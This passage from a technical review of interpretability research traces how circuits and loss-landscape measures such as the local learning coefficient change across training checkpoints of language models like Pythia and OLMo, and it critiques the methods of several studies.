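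Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters, trained to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They wanted to see whether it could find the digits that require carrying a 1. They scored each group by its share of carrying digits, and counted how many groups had their main break after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already flattened:

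| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carrying digits | Groups with a late break |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but not by whether they involved a carry. If the input digits are evenly distributed, a little under half of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so 0.514 is hardly better than chance. POLCA's best group consisted almost entirely of carrying digits and contained about 74% of them.

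Random directions can also produce a group that is 90% pure, which makes the success harder to interpret. It suggests that finding the carrying skill doesn't depend on finding a special direction for it. POLCA also has many chances to succeed, because it forms new groups for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports only the best result. These extra chances can't fully explain the success, since splitting by the 50 largest individual parameters did worse, but they do give POLCA an advantage over a single grouping of the ordinary losses.

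The chosen directions seem more important for finding late changes. But Kangaslahti and colleagues date these changes by the sharpest bend in each curve, using the same formula as Chen and colleagues, and even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups that bend late, and some of those groups may not change abruptly. On a falling loss curve, the formula as written also marks where the fall levels off instead of where it begins.

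They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group consisted of places where the model should predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases in lists. Grouping by ordinary loss found only the early, simple skill of completing nouns made of several tokens.

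These groups are good leads, but Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the labels by hand and didn't test the groups by changing the model. It would help to know how often a random group of tokens gets an equally simple label. The directions also don't immediately identify any heads. One could measure how much of each direction lies in each head's weights, and then ablate the heads with the largest shares while running the model on the group's tokens.

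Averaging over time can also hide changes. In a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants, Lee and colleagues found that training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it had to separate mammals from birds. Summed over the whole run, these effects could nearly cancel. To test the effect of timing, they left "dog" out for 100 epochs at different points in training. This hurt "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000.

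### Choosing a remedy

POLCA helps reveal changes hidden inside averages, but it makes widely spaced checkpoints a bigger problem. Its estimates assume that the slope and curvature change little between checkpoints, which is least likely during an abrupt transition. Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated the contributions every 200 steps for the Wikipedia model and at least every 20 steps for the arithmetic model. They say the two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models are the need for frequent checkpoints and the computation required to find the directions.

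| Problem | Remedy | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| A change falls between checkpoints | save more often in that period, or rerun it from a saved training state | changes at the same time still look like one |
| A checkpoint file is wrong | compare the checkpoints on either side | the original weights are still missing |
| Different kinds of text improve at different times | plot the loss for each kind separately | one token may depend on several skills |
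| Several changes affect the same token | split its loss by direction, as POLCA does | the directions don't name the heads |
| Two changes occur in order, but the link is unclear | suppress the earlier one during training | the suppression may have other effects |

Developers have to choose how far apart to save checkpoints before or during the run, but researchers can split the loss in new ways as long as the checkpoints exist. If the budget doesn't cover both, I'd spend it on early checkpoints first.

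## Circuits traced through the checkpoints of larger language models

Although public checkpoints have gaps, they let researchers follow a circuit through the training of models with a billion parameters or more. Researchers can look for the attention heads that produce a behaviour as soon as it appears, but they will learn much less about the finished model if other heads produce that behaviour by the end of training.

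### The same window, but different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn. In the best-studied one, indirect object identification, the model reads a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The other three tasks require a pronoun of the right gender, a later year than the one mentioned, or a verb that agrees with its subject.

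At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered. The estimate approximates what would happen if that connection carried its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one where Mary gives the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The number of passes through the network doesn't grow with its size, which makes the method practical for hundreds of checkpoints. But the search can't begin until the model shows the behaviour being studied. They say that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, are generally not meaningful.

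The important heads appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday), appeared at around the same time. Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as performance on the name task rose or just before.

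This helps researchers narrow down which checkpoints to study. Only three Pythia checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. A researcher could find the window in the 160-million-parameter model and go straight to those checkpoints in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The window may not apply to other model families. All the Pythia models train on the same dataset with the same batch size, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula already predicts that their induction heads form at similar times.

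Narrowing the search to particular heads is harder because their functions change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4:6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, so it had this function for less than a tenth of the run. The main successor head, 5:9, lost its function towards the end of training, just as 11:0 gained it. A researcher who located 4:6 or 5:9 when its behaviour appeared, then studied it in the finished model, would be studying the wrong head.

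What persisted was the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues worked it out for the name task at the end of training:

1. Induction heads, joined in the larger models by duplicate-token heads, provide information about the repeated name. (A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token.)
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
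3. Name movers copy the other name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

To test whether earlier checkpoints used the same steps, they ablated the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the same target. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. They chose the heads separately at each checkpoint, so the ratio tracks a step in the algorithm rather than particular heads.

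This is good evidence that the model relied mainly on the same three steps throughout. It doesn't rule out a second route, since a ratio of 60% leaves room for one and the test covers only the algorithm found at the end. Tigges and colleagues tested this for only one task, and they expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

A description of the algorithm is therefore more likely than a list of heads to remain accurate after further training. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits in the larger models generally changed less between checkpoints, which makes a list of heads more reliable there, although the pronoun circuit could still change considerably late in training.

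### Two thirds of a circuit from the first 2% of training

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a result that looks much more favorable to narrowing in place. The result comes from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token.

Xu fed the models random sequences in which a pair of tokens, A B, appears once and A appears again at the end. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the second A to B by the attention to other positions. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if this ratio was at least 50.

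| Model | Attention heads | Final induction circuit | Two thirds of it found by | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 heads | 6 billion tokens | 2% |
| OLMo-1B | 256 | 3 heads | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 256 | 4 heads | 41 billion tokens | 0.8% |

Pythia reached this point in the fewest tokens. OLMo looks the quickest in percentages because its run was ten times as long as Pythia's. The circuits are also very small. Two thirds means two out of three heads in the first two models. In OLMoE it must mean either two or three out of four, but Xu's wording doesn't make clear which.

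*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) reached a negative answer to what sounds like the same question. Li looked for signs of previous-token heads in the weights alone of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Pythia encodes position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors by angles that grow with the token's position. A head's query and key weights can then distinguish a token one place back from a token one place ahead only through a particular part of their product. Li measured the share of the rotated weight that lies in this directional part, which is about half for a head with random weights.

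The signature is informative in a finished model. In Pythia-410M, Li removed the directional part from each head in turn. Removing it from head 5:2, which was also the strongest previous-token head out of 384, had the largest effect, raising the model's loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24.

Identifying the head in advance didn't help. Li wrote down the question before downloading any checkpoints, then found the strongest previous-token head at the end of training and traced it back through the earlier checkpoints. In the earliest ones, every head's weights looked random. At step 512, the head already put 0.37 of its attention on the previous token, but it ranked in the bottom 4% of heads for the directional signature. By step 1,000, its attention had reached 0.95 and it ranked in the top 10%. Both models showed the same pattern.

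### Why the two results don't conflict

| | Induction-head screen | Weight-signature test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | final induction heads | final previous-token head |
| Evidence used | what the head attends to | the head's query and key weights |
| When the evidence counts | once the head shows the pattern | before the head shows the pattern |
| Measure of success | share of final heads found | whether the future head stands out |
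| Comparison | attention to random positions | random matrices |
| Checkpoints | 8 to 10 per model | 22 per model |

Xu's and Li's answers can both be right, because they differ mainly in what "identifiable" means. Xu's screen finds heads that already behave like induction heads, so its success shows that many of the final heads start early. Li asked whether anything distinguishes a head before it starts behaving that way.

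Li's result also covers only one signature. The head's attention score of 0.37 at step 512 might have been enough to identify it halfway through its formation, since heads scored only about 0.01 in the earliest checkpoints. But that score, like Xu's screen, works only for a mechanism that is already known.

Xu does offer an early sign that requires less knowledge of the mechanism. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a head's outputs effectively occupy across the test sequences. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared size that lie along each principal direction,

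participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The participation ratio is 1 when a head's outputs lie along a single direction and 10 when they spread equally over ten directions. For head 4:4 of Pythia-1B, the strongest induction head at the end of training, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score first passed the threshold at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. All ten final induction heads that Xu examined had a raised participation ratio at or before the checkpoint where their induction scores passed the threshold.

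But this analysis starts from heads that became induction heads. To use the ratio for prediction, a researcher would also need to know how many heads with a raised ratio never become induction heads, and there seem to be many. When Xu ranked all heads by their participation ratio over training, general-purpose heads in the first two layers and heads that mostly attend to the first token ranked above the induction heads. The ratio may show that a head is specialising in something, but the researcher still needs the induction screen to find out what.

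The lead may have been smaller than it looks, because the checkpoints are far apart. Xu's checkpoints for Pythia-1B jump from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens. Head 4:4 could have passed the threshold anywhere in that gap, so it may have done so at only twice the token count at which its participation ratio rose, rather than twelve times. In the two smaller Pythia models, Li found that previous-token and induction heads formed between 1 and 4 billion tokens, which is almost entirely inside the same gap. The exact order can't be determined from Li's checkpoints either, because there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, when the signature appeared.

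As a control, Xu recalculated the attention ratio in Pythia-1B for randomly chosen target positions. At five checkpoints, 99% of these control values were below about 2, so few heads are likely to pass a threshold of 50 by chance. Li compared the weights with random matrices because even a random query–key product looks quite directional. Fixing the question in advance also guarded against choosing whichever signature happened to work.

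### Heads that join late and heads that leave

The number of final heads that appear early doesn't determine how many early heads last. Xu measured the latter as well, by comparing the final circuit with all the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any head did. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

For example, suppose five heads pass early, four pass at the end, and two belong to both groups. The similarity is 2/7, or 0.29. The five early candidates include half the final circuit, but three of them are wrong, and a researcher with only the early checkpoint couldn't tell which three.

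Even the two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE faded, with their ratios falling from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia, head 7:0 wasn't an induction head when the circuit formed, but it finished with a ratio of 113. OLMo's low similarity came only from heads that joined later, since none of its early heads dropped out.

By contrast, once a head became an attention sink in any of the three models, it stayed one. Attention sinks send most of their attention to the first token, whatever the text is about. Early sinks therefore predict final ones, but this does little to narrow down which heads to study, because 202 of OLMo's 256 heads ended up as sinks.

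Sinks could also skew a stage detector's results. In OLMo, three heads had passed the induction screen by 23 billion tokens, while the share of heads classed as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion. A detector that responds to the total amount of change in attention would probably flag the later period much more strongly, leading someone looking for the induction circuit to compare the wrong checkpoints.

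Xu used ablation to check whether heads that stopped looking like induction heads had really left the circuit. The table shows the change in accuracy on the random sequences, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B: three heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
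| OLMoE: 6:1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: 10:2 alone, now an attention sink | not reported | −0.3 |

The heads that became sinks no longer mattered for induction. Head 6:1 still did, even though its induction ratio had fallen to 1. It had started attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Xu describes as another step of the same computation. Head 3:15 had always been a duplicate-token head and never came close to passing the induction screen. Removing it also caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer.

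These drops are large relative to the final accuracy on this artificial test, which was only about 4 to 5%. With accuracy that low, chance can easily affect the drops, so Xu compared each one with several random ablations. Only OLMoE had heads that changed into duplicate-token heads, and each model had a single training run. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the changes in Pythia-160M, because a head that loses its score on a functional test may still contribute to the task in another way.

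### Subject–verb agreement in eleven runs

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about variation between runs. It studies Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds. The task was to predict "are" rather than "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet".

They scored each head on necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the fraction of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the head's output with its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they replace the head's output with its output on the matching sentence with the other grammatical number ("The key to the cabinet"). A head's overall score is the lower of the two.

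All the runs learned agreement early. A sentence pair counts as right only if the model chooses correctly for both the singular and the plural subject. At step 512, every run got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the 410-million-parameter models was 96.9%, and at the end of training it was 91.7%.

The accuracy gives no hint of what happened to the heads in Pythia-1B:

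| Step | Head 15:7 | Head 15:2 | Head 13:7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | not in the top five |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

A researcher who located the circuit as soon as accuracy levelled off would have chosen heads 15:7 and 15:2. The head that eventually contributed most was barely involved at that point, and it took over so gradually that no single pair of checkpoints marks the change.

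In four of the ten smaller models, the leading head at step 2,000 was still the leading head at the end of training. The other six ended with a different leading head, which was in an earlier layer in three models, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The set of three leading heads changed in every run, including Pythia-1B.

Choosing the early leader would have identified the right final head in 4 of 11 runs. That is too few to locate the mechanism reliably, but a random choice among the 384 heads of a 410-million-parameter model would be right less than 0.3% of the time. The early leader is a sensible first candidate for someone who has only the early checkpoint, but someone with the finished model can rank its heads with the same scan, so the early ranking saves them no work.

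The MLP neurons were more stable than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by a gradient-based score and estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000, and was 31 at the end of training. At least 18 of the final 31 neurons were already among the 42 at step 8,000.

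This does narrow where to look, since the model has about 131,000 MLP neurons. But it works from step 8,000, well after the model has learned agreement, and the pool at step 2,000 is over ten times larger. The estimates are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

Many of the same neurons kept carrying information about number, but the heads through which they acted changed. At each checkpoint, the researchers intervened on a neuron with and without blocking a particular head, to measure how much of the neuron's effect passed through that head. Neurons whose effects had mostly passed through head 15:7 came to act through 13:7 instead. A developmental account would have to track both neurons and heads to capture the continuity as well as the change.

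The new head also reads the number from different places. Both early heads read it almost entirely from the subject, but by the end of training 13:7 got a substantial part of it from the preposition, where other components had made number information available. So the persistence that Tigges and colleagues found in the name task's algorithm may hold here only at a coarse level. The model still stores the number, moves it and chooses a verb, but how it moves the number has changed somewhat.

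### Late reversals

Earlier researchers had noted sudden spikes in the training loss of two of the ten smaller runs. In these runs, the number of neurons needed for agreement rebounded sharply, at about step 83,000 in one and step 123,000 in the other.

The neurons also changed. In the first run, the estimated set had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. In the second, it grew from 35 to 255, and only one of the original 35 remained. A researcher who had mapped either circuit at step 50,000 would have had to map it again from scratch at the end of training.

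The first run stayed accurate on agreement through the loss spike, so the training loss signalled the change in its neurons but the behavioural test did not. This is useful for stage detection because the spike marks a point after which earlier circuit analyses need checking. But there are only two such runs, and a loss spike disrupts training, so it's unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary development.

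The number of neurons can also grow without any spike. In two other runs, it rose from 23 to 48 and from 36 to 58 between steps 50,000 and 143,000. Nearly all the earlier neurons stayed in the set, so a rise in the count does not by itself mean that the model has replaced its circuit.

### Choosing checkpoints for a crosscoder

These four studies mostly traced known mechanisms through every checkpoint or a regular selection of them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used detected changes to decide where to apply a more demanding analysis. This is the clearest practical use of stage detection in models of this size.

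The analysis builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces dictionaries that don't match, so feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. If x_c is the activation that a token produces at checkpoint c, then

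f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b), summed over the checkpoints,

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and x̂_c is the reconstructed activation. The checkpoints share these feature strengths, but each has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising active features that have large decoder weights, which keeps most features at zero for any given token. A feature that exists at only one checkpoint can have decoder weights near zero for the others.

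To choose the checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues plotted two measurements. One was accuracy on subject–verb agreement. The other was the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints, which is high when the activations point in similar directions. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activations changed considerably over the same period. They chose four checkpoints:

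| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Choosing which checkpoints to compare matters because training a crosscoder takes hours of GPU time. Bayazit and colleagues estimate about 6 hours on an A100 for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. At 6 hours each, training one for every neighbouring pair of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take about 918 hours.

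They next measured how much each feature contributed to agreement. The indirect effect (IE) is the change in the model's preference for the right word when the feature is set to zero, which they approximated using gradients. A feature's relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|, summed over the checkpoints.

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The formula ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same values as one that helps equally at both. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual effects as well.

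At 1 billion tokens, the important features in Pythia included detectors for particular word endings, such as "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion it had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Many of the features that were important at the end of training had little effect at 4 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed between those two points. In BLOOM, some features specific to one language gave way to features shared across several, especially languages written in the Latin script.

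The method narrows down when in training to look and suggests what the model has started to represent. However, the features describe the output of a whole layer, so they don't identify the heads or neurons that compute it. Bayazit and colleagues propose extending the method to circuits. They labelled the features by reading the texts that activate them most, which involves some judgement, and found early features harder to interpret.

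Bayazit and colleagues also did not test whether the detected changes led to a better choice of checkpoints than a simple rule would. Someone who knew the usual window for Pythia might well have picked 1 billion tokens, 4 billion tokens and the final checkpoint without measuring anything. The fair comparison would be a crosscoder trained on the same number of checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

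This choice of checkpoints can miss changes like the one in Pythia-1B's agreement heads. The 4-billion-token checkpoint is close to step 2,000, when Yao and colleagues found that head 15:7 ranked first. Head 13:7 had overtaken it by step 18,000, or about 38 billion tokens. Because there is no crosscoder checkpoint between 4 and 286 billion tokens, a crosscoder could at best show that the representations had changed by the later checkpoint, not when they changed. Adding a checkpoint near 38 billion tokens would take only a few more GPU-hours. Accuracy alone gives no reason to add one there, but activation similarity might, since Bayazit and colleagues found that activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

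Crosscoders also work less well on checkpoints that are far apart in training. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for distant checkpoints. More features were also never active in those cases. A feature that seems to appear between two distant checkpoints is therefore weaker evidence than one that seems to appear between two close ones.

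### From pretraining to fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Tigges and colleagues were partly motivated by the question of whether a circuit found in a pretrained model survives fine-tuning, but their evidence comes only from pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues say that earlier crosscoder studies looked only at features that arise in post-training. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which features changed, but not at what step or whether they changed abruptly.

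Stage detection should be easier in fine-tuning than in pretraining in some respects. Researchers can often run fine-tuning themselves and save every checkpoint they want, and they may already have a map of the model's circuits from before it starts. But heads turn over during pretraining, and if they also do so during fine-tuning, the heads that changed most when behaviour suddenly shifted may not be the ones that matter in the finished model. Researchers could test this by ablating those heads in the finished model and, separately, the same number of heads chosen without using the window in which the shift occurred. The window would have helped to locate the mechanism only if ablating the first group affected the behaviour more.

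## Testing the local learning coefficient at a billion parameters

The studies of public checkpoints relied mostly on tests that require some idea of the mechanism, so a general-purpose measure like λ would be especially useful in larger models. The easiest requirement is getting the estimator to run on such a model. The estimate also has to reflect a real property of the model, and its changes have to coincide with the formation of mechanisms. The evidence is strongest for the first requirement, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

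### Rounding Pythia's weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. At that rate, one estimate at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take about 22 days on a single GPU.

Nobody knows the true λ of a model like this, so they compared the estimates with how well each model tolerates quantization (rounding its weights). If many changes to the parameters are harmless, coarse rounding should do little damage. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats.

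Their argument for a link with λ compares two volumes. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d parameters into cells with a volume of about h^d. To keep the loss within ε of its minimum, the cell around the checkpoint has to fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume shrinks like ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A model with a higher λ should therefore need finer rounding. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the required number of levels did rise almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² ≈ 0.98).

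This doesn't confirm the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ can't exceed d/2, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight, but choosing between even two levels takes a whole bit. The formula leaves out constants and applies only as ε approaches zero, so it motivates the comparison but doesn't predict the numbers.

A bigger problem is that λ and the required number of levels both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Urdshals and colleagues note that their curves look similar when they plot them against the training step instead of λ. A stricter test would remove the shared upward trend and compare the changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

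The R² of 0.98 describes only the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues kept. They used steps 2,000 to 90,000, excluding later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable, and left some of the remaining points out of the straight-line fits. At step 90,000, their rounding method failed on the 14M and 70M models. These exclusions may well be reasonable.

The checkpoints start inside the supposed induction window, so they can't show how λ behaves before and while induction heads form. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, λ rose smoothly with training, with no plateaus to mark stage boundaries, unless short ones fell between checkpoints.

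Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, but adding noise of a fixed size did not, possibly because the weights change size during training. The curves for removing attention heads at random were too irregular to compare with λ.

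The estimates seem to order one model's checkpoints sensibly by overall complexity, but their absolute values are less trustworthy. Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates at the theoretically recommended temperature, and the estimate changes with temperature. With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the bias formula given earlier implies that a direction with curvature 10 contributes only half of what it should.

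### When the sampler fails without warning

Some of the error comes from the sampler rather than the settings. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, constructing solutions whose exact λ they could calculate. Lau and colleagues had used the same kind of network but compared their estimates with the lowest λ of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound on the λ of the solution they were measuring. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and less degenerate ones in networks of up to about 10,000.

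The usual convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply to these networks. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient can grow faster than the distance from the minimum. Since SGLD moves in finite steps, it can overshoot. Suppose the loss is w⁴ and each step, ignoring the noise, replaces w with w − 0.01w³. A sampler at 5 moves inwards to 3.75, but one at 15 jumps to −18.75, then to 47, then to about −1,000.

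A researcher will notice when a sampler diverges like this, but plain SGLD can also return a plausible but wrong number. In the benchmark, its average error could be close to zero at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated λ for individual heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer, where no exact values are available. SGLD's curves over training were inconsistent there, and its output contained no obvious sign of a problem.

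RMSProp preconditioning reduces this problem by giving each parameter its own step size, which is smaller for parameters with large recent gradients. Suppose the loss has curvature 10,000 in one parameter and 1 in another. A shared step size has to be small enough for the steep parameter, so the sampler needs about 10,000 times as many steps to explore the flat one. A short run would miss most of the flat parameter's contribution, and the estimate would be too low.

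With RMSProp preconditioning, SGLD was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs and ranked more pairs of networks correctly. Its failures were also easier to spot, because when the step size was too large, its estimates were orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value. An Adam-like sampler was about as accurate but got worse gradually, so Hitchcock and Hoogland consider RMSProp easier to tune when the true λ is unknown.

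The bias also depends on how degenerate the solution is. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at less degenerate ones. The preconditioned samplers overestimated λ at the less degenerate solutions. If training moves a network towards a more degenerate solution, either pattern could exaggerate the fall in λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that deep linear networks may not have every kind of degeneracy found in other models.

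Noise in the loss can distort the trend too. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, used the variance of the loss over the sampled parameters as the measure, which avoids subtracting the loss at a checkpoint that isn't a minimum. But mini-batches add their own variance. Cai estimated this by evaluating several batches at the same parameters, then subtracted it. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, while the corrected one dipped and then rose.

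Cai's correction doesn't solve the problem of measuring at a point where the loss has a slope. On a purely linear loss, the slope raises the variance-based estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the usual one. A researcher could therefore treat a large gap between the two estimates as a sign that the checkpoint is far from a minimum.

### A bracket circuit identified without geometry

None of this tests whether changes in λ mark when mechanisms form in a large model. Testing that requires a mechanism identified without using λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) identifies one in Pythia-1B, then compares it with the geometry of the loss throughout training.

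The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". Ji and colleagues used strings of 128 tokens with four types of bracket and a maximum depth of 16. They scored the model wherever the next token was a closing bracket.

Pythia-1B predicted the right token at 59.5% of these positions. In most of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which would also have been legal at 89% of the positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time. So it has learned a good deal about nesting, but gradually and only partially.

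Ji and colleagues used ablation, attention patterns, probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 of the model's 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs):

| Role | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | the MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Keep track of open brackets | the MLPs of layers 1 to 5, and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read which type has to close next | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
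| Turn that type into a closing bracket | the MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | the MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

They then tested these roles on new strings. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace to represent which brackets were open and removed it from the outputs of the components that track open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random subspaces of the same size. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information in that subspace. But the circuit is large, so a researcher who knew only that a component belonged to it would still have a lot of searching to do.

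### Three ways to summarise curvature

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and used the KL divergence to calculate how far the model's predictions moved. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the unchanged checkpoint is an exact minimum even in the middle of training. This removes the problem of the sloping loss, but the measurement now shows how sensitive the model's current predictions are to changes in the weights, whether or not those predictions are right.

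They used only weight changes small enough to keep the KL divergence within 0.02 nats, the change in loss within 0.1 nats and the change in accuracy within 2 percentage points. In this region, the KL divergence rises almost exactly as a quadratic function of the change in weights, and the Fisher information matrix describes this rise. The matrix's eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the curvatures in independent directions, and they can be summarised in several ways.

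The Fisher trace, as Ji and colleagues define it, is half the sum of the curvatures. If every weight changes by a random amount, typically r times the usual size of a weight in its matrix, the predictions shift by an average KL divergence of about r² times the Fisher trace. The MLP in layer 2 has a trace of 0.51 at the end of training, so random changes of 10% to its weights shift the predictions by about 0.005 nats.

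The gain Fisher measures the curvature in just one direction. It multiplies the component's whole output by 1 + g and measures how quickly the KL divergence rises as g moves away from zero.

The large-temperature count is the closest to λ. It adds up the earlier bias formula over all directions:

count = ½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ).

Here s is the inverse temperature multiplied by r², so the count, despite its name, uses a low temperature in the ordinary sense. Each direction contributes 1/2 if its curvature is far above 1/s and almost nothing if it is far below. Ji and colleagues mostly used s = 10⁶.

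Components with the same trace can have very different counts. A component with one direction of curvature 1 and a component with 100 directions of curvature 0.01 both have a trace of 0.5, but their counts at s = 10⁶ are about 0.5 and 50. Doubling every curvature doubles the trace but barely changes the counts.

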